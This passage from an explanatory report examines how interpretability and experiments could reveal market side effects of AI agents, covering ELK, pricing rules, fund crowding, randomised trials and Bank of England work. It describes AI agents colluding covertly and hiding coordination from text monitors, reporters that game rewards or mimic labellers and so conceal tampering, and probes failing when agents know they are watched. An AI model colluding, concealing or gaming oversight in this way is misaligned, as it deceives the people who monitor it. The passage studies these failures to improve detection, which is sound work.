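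A probe might do better than guessing even on the agent that represents nothing relevant, by tracking the size of the order, as it might with the freight agent's lorry bookings.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Often nobody has records of the harm, so analysts have to label a probe's training examples by their own judgement. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this can go wrong, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond when the diamond is gone.

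To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internals to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can label examples reliably only when they can tell what happened, and on those examples two very different reporters give the same answers:

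- A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

Their answers match on the training data, so the data cannot favour either one. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter. If people sometimes label examples wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

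A probe meant to translate an agent's forecast about saline supplies could instead learn to predict the judgement of the analyst who labelled its training data. Suppose the analyst labels past orders by checking the stock figure on the wholesaler's website, which is usually right. This week the website lists 1,500 bags, but the agent has learned from an email that the manufacturer has recalled 500 of them. A probe that translated the agent's forecast would report a shortage, but one that had learned to predict the analyst's judgement would report none, because subtracting the 800 bags ordered from the 1,500 listed leaves 700 for the hospice.

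The argument does not show that training *would* produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already computed most of what the reporter needs. They look for methods that succeed even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. An analyst with a working probe might reasonably accept more risk.

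One simple remedy proposed was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without translating that state. It could use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with what people can see.

The Jacobian lens needs no human labels, so it cannot reproduce a labeller's mistakes in this way. But it finds what a model is disposed to say, and developers train models partly to say things that people approve of. Its results could therefore differ from what the model represents elsewhere.

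Shortages are easier to study than the vault because the hospice eventually learns whether its saline has arrived. An analyst could test the probe on weeks when the website was wrong and the hospice had kept records. When people rarely report a harm, the available labels would be complaints, so the probe might learn to predict who complains instead of who is harmed.

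## Combining internal evidence with a model of the market

The agent that buys saline may have no forecast about the hospice, but an analyst can still make one. The agent's internals can help show how it decides what to order, and the wholesaler knows its own stock and what other buyers want. To use both, the analyst has to build a model of the market that includes the agent's decision rule.

### Two firms that follow each other's prices

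Suppose firm 1's pricing network amounts to the rule

p₁ = 1 + 0.8p₂

and its rival's amounts to

p₂ = 1 + bp₁

Here b is how much firm 2 adds to its price for each extra pound that firm 1 charges. Substituting the second rule into the first gives

p₁ = 1.8 / (1 − 0.8b)

as long as 0.8b is less than one.

| b | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.80 | £1.00 |
| 0.5 | £3.00 | £2.50 |
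| 0.8 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| 1 | £9.00 | £10.00 |

Firm 1's rule is the same in every row. Interpretability could identify the 0.8 in that rule, but the price also depends on b, which describes firm 2.

This rule is so simple that the analyst could find the 0.8 by running the network twice, since a rival price of £2 produces £2.60 and a rival price of £3 produces £3.40. Internals are more useful if the rule changes at prices nobody has tested. Suppose the network follows the rule until the rival's price reaches £4, then keeps its own price at £4.20. An analyst who had tested rival prices only up to £3 would predict that both firms settle at £5 when b is 0.8, but the network would settle at £4.20 and its rival at £4.36. Finding the limit inside the network would correct that forecast. If b were 0.5, prices would never reach the limit, so finding it would not change the forecast.

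The value of b also determines how accurately the analyst has to read the network. If the analyst reads 0.8 as 0.85, the forecast is 5p too high when b is 0, but 78p too high when b is 0.8.

### Four steps and how they fail

The same procedure could be used for other markets:

1. Extract a decision rule or an important feature from the model.
2. Put it into a simulation with the other firms, customers and suppliers.
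3. Vary whatever is uncertain about them, such as b.
4. Compare the results with records from the real market.

The extracted rule is usually an approximation, and the simulation may apply it in situations where it is least reliable. If simulated prices rise to £9 but the training data included no prices above £4, the analyst should run the original network at £9 before trusting the rule there.

The second step is difficult because rivals' rules are usually secret, so the analyst has to assume them, and those assumptions may determine the result. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulation by Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik, Agnese Leonello and Ettore Panetti in which AI agents decided whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Agents that used Q-learning tended to all stay or all leave, and they sometimes rushed out when the fund's condition did not justify it. Agents built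 on language models panicked less but formed different beliefs about what the others would do, which led to partial and less predictable withdrawals. An analyst who had extracted one investor's rule perfectly could therefore forecast either a run or partial withdrawals, depending on which kind of agent represented the other investors.

Varying b shows how much the answer depends on it, but someone still has to choose the range. If b could be anything from 0 to 1, firm 1's price could be anywhere between £1.80 and £9, which is too wide to be much use to a regulator. The rules may also change during the period the analyst wants to forecast. If customers leave when the price reaches £5, firm 1 will probably retrain its network, and the 0.8 will be out of date.

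Field data can narrow the range, but different markets can produce the same records. Both firms would charge £5 if b is 0.8, but also if firm 2 ignores firm 1 and charges £5 because of its own costs. To distinguish these cases, firm 1 could add £1 to whatever price its network recommends. If firm 2 ignores the change, firm 1 will charge £6 and firm 2 will still charge £5. If b is 0.8, each firm will raise its price in response to the other until firm 1 charges £7.78 and firm 2 charges £7.22. Waiting for prices to change on their own is less informative, because a rise in the cost of a shared ingredient would move both prices whatever the value of b.

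The complete procedure still seems to be a proposal. The audit of pricing tables came close. It extracted every rule and tried each program with new partners, but its market was simulated, so there were no field data for comparison.

### Looking for one feature in several firms' models

A supervisor with access to several firms' models could also compare them for signs of crowding. Suppose ten funds trade the same share, and each fund's daily order has a standard deviation of £20m. If ρ is the correlation between any two funds' orders, the standard deviation of their combined order is

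£20m × √(10(1 + 9ρ))

| Correlation between funds (ρ) | Standard deviation of the combined order |
|---|---|
| 0 | £63m |
| 0.1 | £87m |
| 0.5 | £148m |
| 1 | £200m |

Each fund's own orders vary by the same amount in every row, so an analyst with one fund's model could not tell which row applied. With all ten models, a supervisor might discover that each one contains a feature for rising volatility and sells when that feature is active. Trading records from calm years could show a correlation near zero despite this shared response. The supervisor might therefore detect crowding before a crisis by looking for features that the models share.

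Matching features between models is hard, though, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features. Models that share a feature may also act on it differently. If five of the funds buy when volatility rises and five sell, their orders largely cancel. And the comparison would miss funds that have the same holdings but use different software. Shared holdings were enough to spread losses in August 2007.

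Firms would also be reluctant to hand over models they regard as trade secrets. A fund that rents a commercial language model could not hand over the weights, because only the provider has them. The supervisor could instead send every fund the same scenarios and collect the orders each fund's model would place. This would require much less disclosure, but it could miss reactions to situations nobody thought to test. Publishing the results could also do harm by letting funds learn how their rivals trade.

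### Probes on groups of agents

Researchers have already tried to detect collusion among language-model agents by examining the internals of several agents together. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agents that they had instructed to collude in committee discussions. Their method computes a suspicion score from each agent's activations, then combines the scores into a verdict on the group.

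The best way to combine the agents' scores depends on how many agents are colluding, which the analyst doesn't know. In an invented example with five agents, honest agents' scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For each way of combining the scores, the analyst sets a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest groups.

| Who is colluding | Groups detected by the highest score | Groups detected by the average score |
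|---|---|---|
| Two agents, whose scores rise by 2.5 | 82% | 72% |
| All five agents, whose scores rise by 1 | 39% | 72% |

Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and no method did best on every task in their experiments. On one unfamiliar task, the best method for each of four models separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, but an analyst in the field would have to choose the method in advance.

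The researchers had told the agents in those tests to collude. The detectors transferred only partly to other environments, where collusion arose without instructions. In one of these, the agents stated their coordination in text in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so someone reading only their messages would have missed more than 99% of them. This is a good argument for examining activations, but the partial transfer is a reason to doubt detectors trained only on instructed collusion. According to later work that Rose and colleagues cite, probes still ranked suspicious groups well when the agents knew about the monitoring, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

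Rival firms' pricing agents would be harder to examine this way, because an analyst would need activations from all of them at once. High prices may also involve nothing that a collusion probe could detect. If firm 1 and firm 2 follow the two rules above, they can both charge £5 without either representing an agreement.

An agent that a firm deploys also includes more than a language model. It may keep notes, call other programs and delegate tasks to other agents, and failures can come from how these parts interact. This is a reason to interpret the whole system over its whole run, by recording its plans, its changes to memory and which agent was responsible for each step. Because circuit analysis takes a lot of work, engineers could monitor behaviour continuously and examine circuits only after an incident.

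Suppose one agent saves a wholesaler's stock list on Monday, a second reads it on Friday and orders 800 bags of saline, and a third approves the order. Each model may have handled its own input sensibly, but the record of the whole run shows that the stock figure was four days old. Analyzing whole runs this way is still unproven in practice, and even a complete record of one firm's agents would not include the hospice's demand.

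### Randomising whole markets

An experiment can measure side effects without access to any model, but only if the researchers randomise the right thing. Suppose a wholesaler has 800 bags of saline a week for ten clinics that each want 100, and normally gives each clinic 80. A new purchasing agent sends its clinic's order a few minutes before the other clinics send theirs, and the wholesaler fills the earliest orders first.

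| Clinics using the agent | Bags for each clinic that uses it | Bags for each clinic that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| Five | 100 | 60 |
| All ten | 80 | – |

If researchers give the agent to five of the ten clinics, chosen at random, those clinics each receive 40 more bags than the others. If all ten had the agent, each would receive 80 bags, the same as before, rather than 40 more. Random selection made the two groups alike at the start, but the clinics without the agent each lost 20 bags to the clinics with it, so they no longer show what would have happened if no clinic had it.

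The researchers could avoid this by randomising whole towns, each with its own wholesaler, so that either every clinic in a town uses the agent or none does. Both kinds of town would average 80 bags per clinic, which would correctly show no overall gain. If they added a third set of towns where half the clinics use the agent, they could also measure the 20 bags that the other clinics lose.

If there is only one market, researchers can switch the agent on and off for different periods, as Google did when it changed its routing algorithm on alternate days. But one period can affect the next. A clinic that received 100 bags last week may still have some left and order fewer this week. Researchers can reduce this problem by using longer periods and ignoring the first few days after each switch, but if each period has to be long enough for rivals to retrain their own models, the experiment might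 take months.

Randomising towns also gives less precise results. Suppose 20 towns have ten clinics each, and the outcomes of clinics in the same town have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times that of 200 unrelated clinics, so the 200 clinics provide about as much information as 36 unrelated ones. The towns may also affect each other. If all the wholesalers buy from one manufacturer, early orders in one town can cause a shortage in another.

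Studying the model's internals could make such an experiment more efficient. If an analyst found that the agent orders early only when its stock list shows less than a week's supply, the researchers could run the test in weeks when stock was low. Otherwise they might spend most of the test observing an agent that behaved like any other.

### What financial authorities are doing

Central banks can't cause a financial crisis to see how AI traders react, so they have turned to simulations. The Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI and recommended AI-specific stress tests, in which firms work out how they would cope with an imagined shock. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation but agreed that such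 tests are valuable. She wrote that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when AI trading agents might herd, buying or selling together and so worsening a crisis.

She added that this work could explore how agents' objectives should account for public policy. An agent with such an objective would still need information about other people's losses.

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced one such simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow simple rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. The announcement gave no results.

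A useful stress test would need several rounds. Suppose bad news makes a group of trading agents sell £100m of shares, every £50m of sales lowers the price by 1%, and every 1% fall makes the agents sell another £30m. The first sales lower the price by 2%, which causes another £60m of sales. Those sales cause another £36m, and so on. In total, the agents sell £250m and the price falls by 5%. If the authorities asked each firm only how its agent would respond to the news, they would predict a fall of 2%.

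How urgent this is depends on how many firms let agents trade, and so far few seem to. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of financial firms. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The survey describes only the firms that took part. In November, traders called agentic trading "a long way off" (St. Clair, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, 2026).

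The warnings have nevertheless become more specific. In June 2026, Breeden told a conference in Sintra that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" and that having a person approve everything they do was unrealistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November Hall was also warning of collusion between trading agents. That month, the Financial Policy Committee considered how agents at different institutions might speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments. Business Quarter reports that this could happen even if each system worked as intended.

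The Bank has also explored "kill switches" for halting trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A kill switch could limit the damage even if no one understands the agents. But Adrian (2026), also speaking in Sintra, warned that such tools may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where AI could speed up trading without an exchange's safeguards.

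Authorities have asked firms for more testing and better explanations, which is much less than asking for access to models' weights. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their AI systems have, what risks those systems create and how to control them under stress, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October 2026 that the priority was to use existing powers fully. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including testing and incident management. It has made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

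Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Board, has argued that understanding and testing should come before formal regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November he called for countries, especially China, to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. But he has linked testing mainly to cyber threats.

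Members of Parliament have pressed for more oversight of the companies that supply AI to banks. UK law lets the Treasury designate important suppliers as "critical third parties", but the Treasury had designated none by April 2026. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, was "perplexed" by the delay, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). But designation would not address herding, because the regime, as Breeden describes it, covers the failure or disruption of a supplier's service, and a shared model could cause correlated selling while working perfectly.

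Central banks' own simulations may be the easiest place to try interpreting models' internals. If the simulated fund managers ran on models with publicly available weights, researchers could examine all of them without asking any firm for confidential information. When the managers sold together, the researchers could look for an internal feature their models shared, remove it and rerun the same crisis. If the selling then spread out over time, that feature was probably helping to cause the herding. To learn whether real funds' agents used it too, a supervisor would have to test those agents or obtain their trading records.
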